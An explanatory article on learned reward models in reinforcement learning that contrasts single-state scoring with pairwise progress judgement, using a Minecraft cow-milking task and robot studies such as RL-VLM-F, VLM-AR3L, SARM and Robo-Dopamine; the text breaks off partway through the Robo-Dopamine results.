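# Relative and absolute learned reward models: judging progress between two states or scoring one state at a time

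## How a reward is learned from comparisons

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns a task by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called a reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Programmers have long written a rule by hand to compute the reward for each task. A learned reward model replaces that rule with a function, usually a neural network, that researchers fit to examples or judgements of good and bad behaviour. Some reward models score the agent's current situation. Others compare an earlier situation with a later one and estimate whether the agent has come closer to its goal. Both kinds can learn from judgements that one thing is better than another, and both can keep learning while the agent does, so the reward may change while the agent is still trying to collect it.

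### An agent that has to milk a cow

*VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares reward models on the task of milking a cow in MineDojo, a research platform built on the video game Minecraft. The agent starts with an empty bucket and a cow somewhere nearby, and has 500 steps to find the cow, walk up to it and fill the bucket. At each step it receives one small colour image from a first-person camera, but no coordinates or compass reading.

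The *state* is the game's situation, including where the agent and the cow stand, which way each is facing, and whether there is milk in the bucket. The *observation* is the part of the state that reaches the agent, here the image. A cow behind the agent's back is part of the state but missing from the observation. One picture of a door could also come from many different places in the world, as Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. Papers on reward models often call a single image a "state", as Chen and colleagues do.

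A *transition* is a move from an earlier state to a later one, one or more time steps apart. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and training adjusts it to get as much *reward* as possible. For the cow task, Chen and colleagues also wrote a reward by hand for comparison. It gives 10 points for collecting the milk and a small bonus for getting nearer to the cow. This requires the distance to the cow, which is available from the game's code but not given in the image. For many tasks, no such measurement is available. A hand-written reward for folding a cloth, for example, would have to track many separate points on the fabric.

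*Discounting* makes early reward worth more than late reward. The agent multiplies a reward *n* steps ahead by γⁿ, where γ is a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, the 10 points for the milk are worth about 3.7 at the start if the agent takes 100 steps to collect them, and about 0.5 if it takes 300.

Many learning algorithms also train a *critic*, a second network that predicts how much discounted reward the agent will collect from its current state onwards under its current policy. The policy learns from whether an action turned out better or worse than the critic predicted. A critic is easy to confuse with a reward model because both can turn a state into a number, but the reward model supplies the rewards that the critic learns to predict.

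A *replay buffer* stores past experience, which some algorithms keep learning from long after the policy that produced it has changed.

### The training loop

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set up the loop that most later work follows, with people as the judges. The people watched pairs of short video clips and picked the better one, usually within three to five seconds. They judged less than 1% of the agent's experience. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, put a vision-language model (VLM), a model that reads both images and text, in the place of the human judge. For the cow task the loop runs like this:

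1. The agent plays. Its early policy is close to random, so most of the images show grass, sky and now and then a distant cow. The program stores them.
2. The program draws pairs of stored images at random. A single 500-step episode contains 124,750 possible pairs, far too many to label. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a study of alternatives to pairwise labels, describes the usual remedy, which is a fixed budget of comparisons per round. Chen and colleagues draw 50 pairs for every 1,000 steps of play.
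3. The VLM receives both images, the goal "milk a cow" and a question: "Is the goal better achieved in Image 1 or Image 2?" Its answer, stored with the pair, is a *comparison label*. It may also answer that it is unsure or sees no difference.
4. The reward model trains on the labels collected so far.
5. The policy trains on rewards from the updated reward model.
6. The improved policy takes the agent to places it has not been. For the first time a cow fills the whole frame, or the bucket holds milk. The reward model has no labels for such images, so its first outputs for them are extrapolations. The new images go into the store, and the loop starts again.

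In step 5, the rewards already in the replay buffer came from an older version of the reward model. Wang and colleagues therefore recompute the reward of every stored transition each time the model changes, a practice they adopted from an earlier method called PEBBLE. The problem is milder in the cow task because Chen and colleagues train the policy with PPO, an algorithm that learns only from fresh experience. They use the stored images for comparisons, not for training the policy.

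One reason to train a reward model instead of querying the VLM at every step is that the queries are slow. Phi-3.5-Vision, a small open model that Chen and colleagues tested, takes 0.38 seconds per question on a consumer graphics card, or more than three minutes for a 500-step episode. They estimate that training a separate network cuts the number of VLM queries about twentyfold.

VLM labels also contain errors. Chen and colleagues built 100 test pairs for each task, and the second image was better in half of them, so guessing would score 50%. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the late-2024 model that labelled their main experiments, got 78% right on the cow task. Phi-3.5-Vision got 90% on that task but only 54% on a drawer-opening task. Newer models may well label better, but a reward model in this loop has to tolerate some wrong labels.

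The two designs might differ at step 6. A reward model can do well on every stored pair and still fail on what the agent does next. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning systems for robots, makes the general point that accuracy on existing records does not guarantee reliability once optimisation drives the policy into new states. The standard solution is to keep labelling during training, which Christiano and colleagues found kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. Because this makes the reward change during training, they chose learning algorithms that tolerate such changes.

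### From comparisons to scores

A comparison label carries little information: this image is better than that one. To get scores out of many such labels, most researchers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The *Bradley–Terry model* gives each item *i* a hidden score *r*ᵢ and makes the probability of preferring one item to another depend on the difference between their scores:

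$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives a score of 2 to an image with a cow straight ahead and a score of 1 to an image of empty meadow. The predicted probability that the judge prefers the cow image is then e² / (e² + e¹) ≈ 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a gap of 5 gives more than 0.99. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

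Training compares this prediction with the label. Let *y* be 1 if the judge preferred *i* and 0 if the judge preferred *j*. The *cross-entropy loss* for the pair is

$$L = -\,y \log P(i \succ j) \;-\; (1-y)\log P(j \succ i)$$

and training adjusts the network to make the average loss over all labelled pairs as small as possible. If the VLM did prefer the cow image, the loss in the example is −log 0.73 ≈ 0.31. If it preferred the meadow, the loss is −log 0.27 ≈ 1.31, and the correction is correspondingly larger. In the first case the loss pushes the cow image's score up and the meadow's score down, each with a force of 0.27, the probability that the model had assigned to the wrong answer. The more confidently the model already agrees with a label, the less that label changes it.

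The original version compares clips one to two seconds long, and its formula adds up the rewards of all the frames in each clip. Wang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both compare single images instead. Chen and colleagues say they do this because VLMs still reason less reliably about several frames at once in visually complex scenes.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 fit a label as well as scores of 2 and 1, so the comparisons don't determine where zero lies. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading such a model's raw score as an absolute measurement. Christiano and colleagues set the zero point by *normalisation*, rescaling the rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread before training the policy on them.

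The size of a gap also depends on how consistently the judge answers, and not only on how much closer to the goal one image is. Suppose the VLM judged many near-identical pairs of a cow image and a meadow image, and picked the cow 78% of the time. The loss is smallest when the predicted probability is also 0.78, which means a gap of about 1.27. A more accurate judge that picked the cow 90% of the time would produce a gap of about 2.20 for the same pair of situations. Christiano and colleagues partly corrected for inconsistent answers by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, even when the right answer is obvious.

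The same loss can train a network that takes both images together and returns the probability directly, instead of scoring each image separately. The pairwise model of Chen and colleagues works this way.

### What "absolute" and "relative" can mean

Researchers use these two words for at least three different properties of a reward model, and the properties vary independently.

One difference between reward models is their input. A model may take one state and return a score for it, or take two states and return a judgement about the change between them.

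Reward models also differ in their *training signal*. People or VLMs can supply scores ("this image is a 0.6") or comparisons ("this image is better than that one"). Wang and colleagues tried both signals with a reward model that takes a single image. Their main method learns from comparisons. A baseline called VLM Score learns from numbers between 0 and 1 that the VLM assigns to each image separately.

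The last is the *anchor*, a fixed reference, such as the start or the goal, that sets the scale. The VLM Score baseline has one because its prompt defines 1 as a perfectly achieved goal, but a Bradley–Terry score has none. A model that takes two states can also have an anchor. Robo-Dopamine, a reward model for robots, compares a "before" image with an "after" image and returns a signed step between −1 and 1. It also receives images of the start and the goal. It scales each step to the distance already covered or still remaining, so the progress accumulated over a chain of steps stays between 0 and 1.

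| Reward model | States it judges at once | Training signal | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-VLM-F, main method | one | comparisons | none |
| RL-VLM-F, VLM Score baseline | one | scores from 0 to 1 | goal |
| VLM-AR3L, pairwise model | two | comparisons | none |
| Robo-Dopamine | two | numerical amounts of progress | start and goal |

Papers disagree about whether the top row is relative or absolute. RL-VLM-F, for example, contains two models: a VLM that compares two images, and a reward network that learns from the VLM's labels and scores one. Whether the method counts as relative or absolute depends on which of the two is being classified. Chen and colleagues call it absolute because the network that rewards the agent scores one state at a time. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists it under "Relative" because its scores get their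 meaning from comparisons. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates a model's input from its output, but lists RL-VLM-F among the comparison methods on both counts.

Liang and colleagues sort 114 methods into five families according to what a model's output represents. *Outcome* models judge whether the task is done or is about to fail. *Absolute Progress* models estimate how far along the agent is, on an anchored scale. *Relative* models judge which of two or more states, actions or attempts is better. *Temporal Value* models estimate which stage the attempt has reached, how much time it still needs or how much reward to expect from here on. *Hybrid* models combine several of these. This division is useful for interpreting scores, because a Bradley–Terry score of 1.4 does not mean that the agent is any particular fraction of the way to the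 milk.

The number of states a reward model takes as input is more useful for comparing stability than its training signal or whether it has an anchor. Chen and colleagues train their single-state and pairwise models on comparison labels from the same VLM, with the same kind of loss, and neither model has an anchor. The training signal and the anchor therefore can't explain why one model would be more stable than the other. By design, the models differ in whether the network takes one image or two. From here on, "single-state" or "absolute" means that the reward model takes one state, and "pairwise" or "relative" means that it takes two, whatever labels it learned from. RL-VLM-F is absolute in this sense, and Robo-Dopamine is relative even though it has anchors.

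Chen and colleagues claim that the difference matters in step 6 of the loop. They say a pairwise model's reward for a familiar transition stays stable when new states arrive and the model updates, whereas a single-state model may give an old state a drastically different score. In the cow task, suppose the agent has already learned to turn towards a cow and walk up to it. It then fills the bucket for the first time, the VLM labels the new images, and both reward models retrain. The questions are which model still rewards the familiar walk as it did before, and whether that makes the agent better at milking cows.

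## The case for scoring single states

A single-state model turns each observation into a reward with one evaluation. A pairwise model also needs an earlier observation, and its designer has to choose how much earlier. In the cow task, two images one step apart look almost identical, while two images fifty steps apart may show different corners of the meadow.

The score also doesn't depend on the agent's route. An agent standing in front of a cow gets the same score whether it walked straight there or circled the meadow first. In *VLM-AR3L*, Chen and colleagues favour adding a pairwise reward, but they agree that single-state scores are stable wherever all states have a consistent order, because each state then has a fixed value independent of the agent's trajectory. If the score at step 200 is wrong, the score at step 201 can still be right. With a pairwise model, the distance covered so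 far is a sum of many small steps, and the errors in those steps add up over the episode as *accumulated error*.

Single-state scores also let researchers compare whole attempts. A researcher with 200 recordings of a robot folding a shirt can score the last moment of each, keep the best recordings, and count any attempt that scores above a threshold as finished. Liang and colleagues tested 27 reward models on RRM-Bench-1K, their collection of real-robot videos, and found that the best models' final scores rank whole attempts well enough to select and filter them.

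How fully these advantages apply depends on the scoring scale. Some models learn scores that only rank states, while others use a scale on which 1 means the task is done.

### Free-scale scores: RL-VLM-F

RL-VLM-F (2024) learns its scores from comparisons alone. Wang and colleagues query the VLM in two stages. They first ask it to describe each image and any difference between the two in terms of the goal. They then repeat its answer in a second prompt and ask for the comparison label. They discard pairs if the VLM answers that it is unsure or that there is no difference. When they merged the two stages into a single prompt, success fell on three of the four tasks they tried.

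Wang and colleagues trained a small image network on the labels with the Bradley–Terry loss. For pole balancing and the robot-arm tasks, the network has four convolutional layers, which detect patterns in an image. For cloth, rope and water, they used ResNet-18, a larger standard network. In both cases they trained an ensemble of three copies, each with a final tanh function that keeps its output between −1 and 1.

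These limits cap the gap between two scores at 2, so the predicted probability of a preference can never exceed 0.88. Suppose a close-up of a cow already scores 0.95 when the first image of a full milk bucket arrives, and the VLM prefers the bucket. The bucket can score at most 0.05 higher than the cow, so training can widen the gap further only by lowering the cow's score. The limits do not anchor the scores, however, since nothing ties a score of 1 to a finished task.

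The reward model can change in this way many times during training. On the drawer-opening task, Wang and colleagues collected 40 new comparisons every 4,000 steps, up to a limit of 20,000 comparisons. A run that reached the limit would update the reward model 500 times over two million steps. For rope straightening, they collected 100 comparisons every 5,000 steps, up to 12,000 comparisons. The limit for cloth folding was only 500 comparisons because they had limited access to GPT-4V, the VLM that labelled that task.

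On all seven tasks, policies trained this way did better than policies trained on the VLM Score baseline, in which the VLM scored each image directly. On the drawer task, most of the VLM's direct scores were 0, and the network trained on them probably learned to return 0 everywhere because that kept its error small. The scores learned from comparisons had many local dips along an expert's run, but on two of the three tasks that Wang and colleagues plotted, they still peaked where the task was most complete. The labels came from VLMs released in 2023, so the result is weak evidence about how well current VLMs would score images directly.

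### An anchor at completion: TOPReward

Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, get an anchored score from a VLM without training a reward model at all. A VLM writes text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one it computes a probability for every token it could write next. TOPReward uses these probabilities directly. The VLM receives the video up to time *t*, a statement that the video shows a robot completing the task, and a request to decide whether the statement is true. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the next token is "True":

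$$r_t = \log p(\text{True} \mid \text{video up to } t,\ \text{instruction})$$

The score is the natural logarithm of a probability, so a probability of 0.01 scores −4.6, 0.5 scores −0.69, and 1 scores 0. The completed task, with a probability of 1, is therefore the scale's fixed reference point. The scale has no lowest value, so the researchers rescale each episode to run from 0 to 1 for plots and tests of ordering. Rescaling requires the whole episode, which an agent doesn't have while it is still acting.

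TOPReward needs a VLM that exposes its token probabilities, but no demonstrations or comparison labels. It also avoids asking the VLM to write a percentage, which open models do poorly. Chen and colleagues tested both approaches with the open model Qwen3-VL-8B on 497 successful robot attempts at 113 tasks. They measured how closely the order of the scores matched the order of the frames, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The result was 0.94 for TOPReward and 0.32 when the same VLM had to write a percentage for each frame.

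The scores can also separate successes from failures. To test this, the researchers combined the growth in evidence for completion during the video with the answer to a yes-or-no question about the whole video. With the larger Qwen3-VL-32B, the combined score ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 96.5% of the time, in a set of 150 successes and 129 failures.

The absolute level of the score is harder to use. On 150 successful videos paired with the right instruction, the average score was −1.68, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.19. With instructions from other tasks, the average fell to −5.04, or about 0.006. The score clearly depends on the instruction, but a threshold for "done" would have to come from examples, because finished tasks don't have probabilities near 1. The prompt's format also matters. When Chen and colleagues put the same prompt in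 chat format, Qwen3-VL-8B's average match with frame order dropped from 0.945 to 0.500.

TOPReward takes a video, but it still counts as a single-state model here because it judges one moment and uses the earlier frames only to help establish what the situation is. These frames make its score partly dependent on the route, so two videos that end in the same image can receive different scores. The same holds for the models below, which also use several frames.

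### Progress learned from demonstrations: ReWiND and SARM

A recording of someone completing a task gives two progress values without any manual labeling, because the task has not begun in the first frame and is complete in the last. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) labels the frames in between by elapsed time, so frame *t* of a video with *T* frames gets *t*/*T* and the middle frame gets 0.5. The model learns to predict this label from the frames so far and a written instruction. If the instruction belongs to a different video, every label is 0.

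ReWiND needs about five demonstrations for each of 15 to 20 tasks in the robot's own surroundings. Zhang and colleagues add about 356,000 recordings from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of robot data, so that the model can score tasks it has no demonstrations for. The anchor at 1 is less dependable on those tasks. The researchers considered detecting success with a score threshold but rejected it because the range of scores varies between new tasks. Instead, a person tells the robot when it has succeeded.

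Elapsed time is a poor measure of progress when demonstrations differ in length and order. In *SARM*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) give the example of folding a T-shirt. Flattening a badly crumpled shirt takes much longer than flattening a neat one, so the same flat shirt can get a progress label anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

Their model, SARM, anchors the scale at the boundaries between stages as well. People watch each demonstration and mark where each stage starts and ends. The researchers then compute the average share of time that each stage takes across all the demonstrations. If ᾱₖ is the share of stage *k*, Pₖ₋₁ is the sum of the shares of all earlier stages, and τ is the fraction of the current stage that has passed, the label is

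$$y = P_{k-1} + \bar{\alpha}_k\,\tau$$

In one of the two datasets, grabbing the shirt takes 5% of the time, moving it to the centre 5%, flattening it 25%, folding it 55% and putting it away 10%. A shirt that has just been flattened therefore always gets a progress label of 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.35, however long the flattening took. Halfway through folding, the label is 0.35 + 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.625. One network estimates the stage, and a second estimates the progress within it.

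This takes more human work than ReWiND. For T-shirts alone, people annotated 500 demonstrations with these five stages and another 200 with eight finer ones. SARM was also more accurate. On 36 attempts by a real robot, split evenly among successes, partial successes and failures, SARM put 35 in the right group and ReWiND put 27.

*SARM2* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reduces the annotation by replacing task-specific stages with 21 basic actions, such as pouring or pulling, that recur across tasks. One model can then cover many tasks, although its target is still a measure of time, the fraction of the episode that remains.

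### A frozen model cannot drift

*Score drift* is a change in the reward for the same state or transition after an update to the reward model or its normalisation. In *VLM-AR3L*, Chen and colleagues attribute drift in single-state scores to shifts in scaling or normalisation during retraining. RL-VLM-F fits this description because it can update its reward model hundreds of times in a run.

A reward model trained beforehand and then frozen gives the same output for the same input throughout policy training. TOPReward's raw score has this property as long as nobody changes the VLM or the prompt. ReWiND has it too, because it trains the reward model first and leaves it unchanged while the policy learns.

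Anchored labels add a second kind of stability, which would last through retraining. Zhang and colleagues argue that fixed progress targets are "more stable to train on" than relative ones. A frame's label *t*/*T* stays the same however many other videos join the dataset, whereas a Bradley–Terry score depends on which other images the judge has compared it with. SARM's labels are slightly less fixed, because new demonstrations with slower flattening would raise that stage's average share and shift the labels in every video.

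A frozen reward can also be used to train a policy. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of reinforcement learning with ReWiND raised the average success rate over five tasks from 12% to 68%. The reward also included the person's success signal, so the gain can't be attributed to the learned scores alone. In simulation, on tasks without demonstrations, policies trained with only the success signal had success rates close to zero, while the full ReWiND reward raised the typical success rate to 79%.

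The policy will reach states that the demonstrations never contained, and a frozen reward model can't learn from them. As a compromise, Chen and colleagues in *SARM2* adapted the reward model once, using people's annotations of about 100 attempts by an early version of the policy, and then kept it fixed while the robot practised. Success rose from 58% to 100% at folding shorts and from 50% to 90% at cleaning a whiteboard.

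If a reward model's scores stay constant, any errors in them persist too. Liang and colleagues cite CriticHack, a study in which training a policy against a frozen learned reward could raise task success while also making the robot handle the wrong object more often. Continuing to retrain the reward model could correct such an error, but it might also change other scores.

A frozen reward model can't drift, whether it scores one image or compares two. Freezing therefore addresses the objection that single-state scores are unstable, but it doesn't show that they are better than pairwise comparisons. Drift can be a reason to prefer one approach only when the reward model or its normalisation changes while the policy is learning.

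### When later does not mean better

The main objection to progress scores concerns their labels. A label based on elapsed time treats each frame as better than the one before, but people who operate robots by remote control pause, drop things and try again. If an operator sets a block down crooked, then lifts it off to start over, the label rises throughout, so the model learns to count the crooked block as progress. SARM's stages reduce this problem but don't eliminate it, because the labels within each stage still depend on elapsed time. SARM's training data excluded demonstrations with serious mistakes.

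Researchers often test reward models by checking whether scores rise with time in successful demonstrations. A model that tracked only elapsed time would pass this test perfectly, so the test can't show whether a model is scoring the state of the task. Across the 27 models that Liang and colleagues tested, scores within an attempt followed how far the attempt had run more closely than the actual state of the task.

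Shuffling a video's frames keeps a VLM from using their order to judge progress. In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) show a VLM the shuffled frames and ask how complete the task is in each. This method, called GVL, produced the written percentages in the comparison with TOPReward. When the frames were in their original order, the VLM's scores followed a few straight rising lines. Shuffling produced more varied curves, which better reflected differences in video quality. However, without further training, a VLM of that generation still needed to see the frames together. On one robot dataset, the correlation between its scores and the true order was 0.74 when it saw the whole batch and −0.08 when it scored each frame alone.

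In ReWiND, Zhang and colleagues create artificial setbacks by cutting a demonstration at a random point and playing part of it backwards. In a 100-frame video of a robot picking up a cup, they might stop at frame 60 and then run back to frame 40. The result looks like a robot that grasped the cup and dropped it, and the progress labels rise to 0.6 and then fall to 0.4. They had the model rank failed, nearly successful and successful attempts at new tasks. Agreement with the correct ranking was 0.82 with rewound videos in the training data and 0.56 without them.

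They also found that the network could use the frame count as a shortcut, so they mark only the first frame's position. Marking every position improved the match with time on new demonstrations from 0.79 to 0.85, but reduced agreement on rankings from 0.82 to 0.71. SARM also uses rewound frames. Without them, it sorted 30 of the 36 robot attempts correctly instead of 35, but its error on human demonstrations hardly changed.

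Rewinding video imitates a robot that undoes its work, but not one that pauses. World Value Models, one of the methods in the survey by Liang and colleagues, reverses some stretches of video and repeats others. The repeated stretches more closely resemble a robot that has stalled.

Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, use the real mistakes in demonstrations instead of manufacturing them. For each mistake, an annotator marks only the moment when the operator starts to correct it. The researchers assume that the situation was better some time before this moment and becomes better again some time after it, so they label frames from before and after as preferable to frames around it. Pairs close to the marked moment get more weight because the assumption is safest there. They train the model on these pairs with a Bradley–Terry loss and use ordinary elapsed-time labels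 to set the scale elsewhere in the video. The model uses comparisons only in training, and still returns one score for the current moment from a window of eight frames.

The researchers trained this model, ReTVL, on 30 demonstrations for each of four robot tasks and tested it on 20 others per task. They measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, whether a model scores the moments before a mistake above the moment of correction. ReTVL reached 0.740 and TOPReward reached 0.329. Robometer, a reward model trained on large amounts of robot data, reached only 0.086, although its scores had the best match with time on clean demonstrations, at 0.994. Drawing a dip into the progress labels by hand, instead of using comparisons, gave 0.486.

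Qin and colleagues then used the scores to weight each part of a demonstration when training a policy by imitation. Average success over the four tasks was 80%, compared with 62.5% using weights from a progress model without retry labels and 41.25% using equal weights. They have not yet used ReTVL as a reward for an agent that learns by trial and error. Their assumption also fails when the first correction doesn't work, because the labels then show a recovery that never happened.

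## The case for judging pairs of states

A single-state model has to score an image of a meadow with a distant cow on a scale that covers the whole task, including a full milk bucket that the agent may not have produced yet. A pairwise model only has to judge whether the agent has come closer to its goal since an earlier image. If the cow is a speck in the earlier image and fills half of the later one, the agent has come closer, and that judgment should still hold after the agent fills its first bucket.

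In *VLM-AR3L*, Chen and colleagues argue that pairwise models rely less on a "global understanding of the task space" than models that score one state at a time. The benefit should be largest early in training, when the agent has explored little of the task. But judging progress sometimes requires that wider understanding. For example, if a fence separates the agent from a cow it needs to reach and the gate is behind the agent, the agent has to turn away and walk to the gate. The cow is then out of view, so a model that compares images from before and after could treat the move as a setback.

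Comparisons are also easier to label than scores, as RL-VLM-F's drawer task showed. This is a reason to collect comparisons, but it doesn't justify preferring a pairwise model, because RL-VLM-F used its comparisons to train a single-state model.

Pairs have a clearer advantage when the labels come from videos. A 100-frame video of a successful attempt has 100 frames to score but 9,900 ordered pairs to compare. The later frame comes first in half of those pairs, so the model gets examples of lost progress without anyone recording a failure.

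### Direction only: VLM-AR3L

In VLM-AR3L's small pairwise network, an image encoder turns each of the two images into an *embedding*, a list of 128 numbers, using the same weights for both. The model joins the two lists end to end and passes the 256 numbers through a layer of 64 units to two outputs, one for each image. A softmax function converts the outputs into probabilities that add up to 1. Chen and colleagues train three copies of the model from different random starting weights and average their probabilities.

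While the agent plays, the model compares the current image with the one from 16 steps earlier. The gap makes changes easier to detect, and its exact length mattered little when the researchers varied it.

The model makes each comparison twice, once in each order. Let *p*₊ be the probability it gives the current image when that image comes first, and *p*₋ the probability it gives the earlier image when the earlier one comes first. The reward is

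$$R = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } p_+ > 0.52 \text{ and } p_- < 0.48 \\ -1 & \text{if } p_- > 0.52 \text{ and } p_+ < 0.48 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the agent has walked towards a cow, and *p*₊ is 0.70 and *p*₋ is 0.35. The model favours the current image in both orders, so the reward is +1. If *p*₋ were 0.60 instead, the model would favour whichever image it was shown first, and the reward would be 0.

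A single-state Bradley–Terry model gives the same probabilities whichever image comes first, because it subtracts one score from the other. If it gives the current image a probability of 0.70, it gives the earlier image exactly 0.30 in either order. The pairwise network has separate weights for the first 128 numbers and the last 128, so swapping the images can change the probabilities. Only the image encoder treats the two images alike, although Chen and colleagues call the architecture "inherently symmetric".

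The labels make contradictions more likely. The pairwise model has no output for the VLM's "unsure" or "no difference" answers, so Chen and colleagues count them as votes for the first image. The model can therefore learn from pairs that look alike to favour whichever image comes first. Suppose the agent stands still in front of a tree, and *p*₊ and *p*₋ are both 0.80. A rule that used only *p*₊ would give a reward of +1 at every step, while the two-way check gives zero. When the researchers removed the check, performance dropped notably.

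The threshold of 0.52 filters out much less. Probabilities of 0.53 and 0.47 earn the same +1 as 0.99 and 0.01. This rounding hides many changes in the model, since *p*₊ can fall from 0.95 to 0.60 after an update without affecting the reward. It also discards the size of the agent's progress, so getting slightly closer to the cow earns as much per step as filling the bucket.

Comparing images 16 steps apart can also reward the same progress repeatedly. If a cow comes into view at step 100 and stays in view, every comparison from step 100 to step 115 is between an image with a cow and an earlier one without, so a single turn towards the cow could earn +1 sixteen times.

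The model compares nearby moments to reward the agent during play, but it rarely trains on such pairs. The program draws training pairs at random, so once the store holds 100,000 images, only about one pair in 3,000 comes from moments 16 or fewer steps apart. Most pairs come from different episodes, and the model has to generalise from them to a short walk across the meadow.

### Relative size: Robo-Dopamine

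In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a VLM to estimate both the direction and the size of a robot's progress. The model takes a written task and images of the "before" and "after" states from up to three cameras. It outputs the progress between them as a signed whole percentage, which the researchers call a *hop*.

The training labels come from successful recordings. People mark the moments where one sub-task ends and the next begins. The researchers then take the same number of frames from each sub-task and space their progress values evenly from 0 to 1. In a task with four sub-tasks, each one covers a quarter of the scale, however long it takes. (SARM instead gives each stage its average share of the time.)

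If Φₚ is the progress before a transition and Φ_q the progress after it, the hop is

$$H = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\Phi_q - \Phi_p}{1 - \Phi_p} & \text{if } \Phi_q \ge \Phi_p \\[2ex] \dfrac{\Phi_q - \Phi_p}{\Phi_p} & \text{if } \Phi_q < \Phi_p \end{cases}$$

A forward hop is the fraction of the remaining distance the robot has just covered, and a backward hop is the fraction of its earlier progress it has just lost. Going from 0.4 to 0.7 covers 0.3 of the remaining 0.6, so the hop is +0.5. Going back from 0.7 to 0.4 loses 0.3 of the earlier 0.7, so the hop is about −0.43.

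To rebuild progress from a chain of hops, the program reverses the calculation. From 0.4, a hop of +0.5 adds half of the remaining 0.6 and gives 0.7. From 0.7, a hop of −0.43 removes 43% of 0.7 and gives about 0.4 again. The result always stays between 0 and 1, because a hop of +1 covers the remaining distance and a hop of −1 removes the progress so far. Adding up plain differences can give a result outside this range. If a model overestimates each of ten steps of 0.1 by 0.02, the total is 1.2.

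The total can stay in range and still be wrong because errors accumulate. Suppose the robot stands still at the start and the model wrongly returns a hop of +0.05 at every step. The rebuilt progress reaches 0.64 after 20 steps and 0.92 after 50. The hop formula only stops the total from passing 1.

#### Combining three estimates

To limit accumulated error, Tan and colleagues query the model three times at each step and average the results:

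- The *step-by-step* estimate adds the latest hop to the previous progress estimate.
- The *start-anchored* estimate is the hop from the start image to the current image. Progress at the start is 0, so this hop equals the current progress.
- The *goal-anchored* estimate is 1 plus the hop from the goal image to the current image. This hop is negative unless the task is complete.

If the three estimates are 0.75, 0.62 and 0.58, the average is 0.65, and the next step-by-step estimate starts from that average. In the example of the robot that stands still, two correct anchored estimates of 0 would keep the average below 0.03, however long the robot waited.

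The anchored estimates make Robo-Dopamine only partly pairwise. The start and goal images stay the same throughout an attempt, so each anchored estimate depends only on the current state. Two thirds of the average is therefore in effect an anchored single-state score, though the model that computes it learned from pairs.

The anchored estimates can also be wrong, especially when the robot reaches situations unlike those in the training data. Tan and colleagues found that the two estimates tend to disagree there, and they offer an optional rule that uses the disagreement as a warning. The program divides the gap between the two estimates by their mean and calls the result *d*. It then multiplies the update to the progress estimate by a weight

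$$w = e^{-\alpha d^2}$$

where α sets how strongly disagreement counts. With α = 20, the value in one of their simulation set-ups, estimates of 0.58 and 0.62 give a weight of about 0.91, so the update goes through almost in full. Estimates of 0.3 and 0.9 give a weight close to zero, and the progress estimate stays where it was. The rule is stricter near the start of a task. The same gap of 0.04 around a mean of 0.1 gives a weight of only 0.04.

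Both estimates come from the same network, however, so they could share an error. If the network mistakes a block resting beside a slot for one inside it, the start-anchored and goal-anchored estimates may both be high, and the rule would then give the wrong answer full weight.

#### Training data and accuracy

The training set contains 35 million examples from about 3,400 hours of video. About 60% of the material comes from real robots, 13% from simulation and 26% from people working with their hands. The researchers select the examples so that large jumps and setbacks appear as often as small steps. They also vary the time between the two images, because the same amount of progress may take one second or ten. About 5% of the examples show almost no change and are labeled 0, so the model can output "no difference", which VLM-AR3L's network cannot do.

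All this takes far more computing power than VLM-AR3L. The larger, 8-billion-parameter version of the model trained for about 14 days on 128 H100 processors, while a complete VLM-AR3L run, including policy training, usually takes less than a day on one graphics card. Tan and colleagues also list slow reward calculations during policy training as an unsolved problem.

In a test on 180 attempts by real robots to stack blocks, fold clothes and clear a desk, the model correctly sorted 92.8% into successes, partial successes and failures. With only one camera view, its accuracy was 83.9%, the same as that of GPT-5, a general-purpose model from 2025 without this training. The extra cameras therefore account for the model's whole lead over GPT-5 in this test.

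In one recording, a person moved the board as a robot approached it to insert a block. The robot missed, and the model's estimate of progress fell sharply. The robot then lined the block up again and inserted it, and the estimate rose to its peak.

#### Results for policies

For policy training, Tan and colleagues turn the progress estimate Φ back into a reward:

$$r_t = r_{\text{success}} + \gamma\,\Phi_{t+1} - \Phi_t$$

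This is potential-based shaping with the estimated progress as the potential. The success reward is 1 once estimated progress reaches 0.95, so the learned model also determines when the task counts as finished.

They tested this reward on eight real-robot tasks, including inserting a block, completing an electrical circuit and zipping up a bag. They adapted the reward model to each task with one human demonstration. The policies started from a further 20 to 30 demonstrations, and a person could step in to correct unsafe actions. The average success rate was 95.2%, compared with 68.0% for a reinforcement-learning method that received a reward only for success. Policies that only imitated 50 demonstrations succeeded 9.8% of the time.

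In ten simulated tasks, the final success rates were almost equal, at 81.0% with the learned reward and 79.9% with only the success reward. The learned reward mainly sped up training in these tasks, where the policy needed 395 attempts instead of 560 to reach 80% of its final success rate.

Neither comparison includes a detailed single-state reward, so they show the value of frequent feedback more than the value of pairs. A test on three of the real tasks comes closer to the question. Tan and colleagues trained policies with each progress estimate alone:

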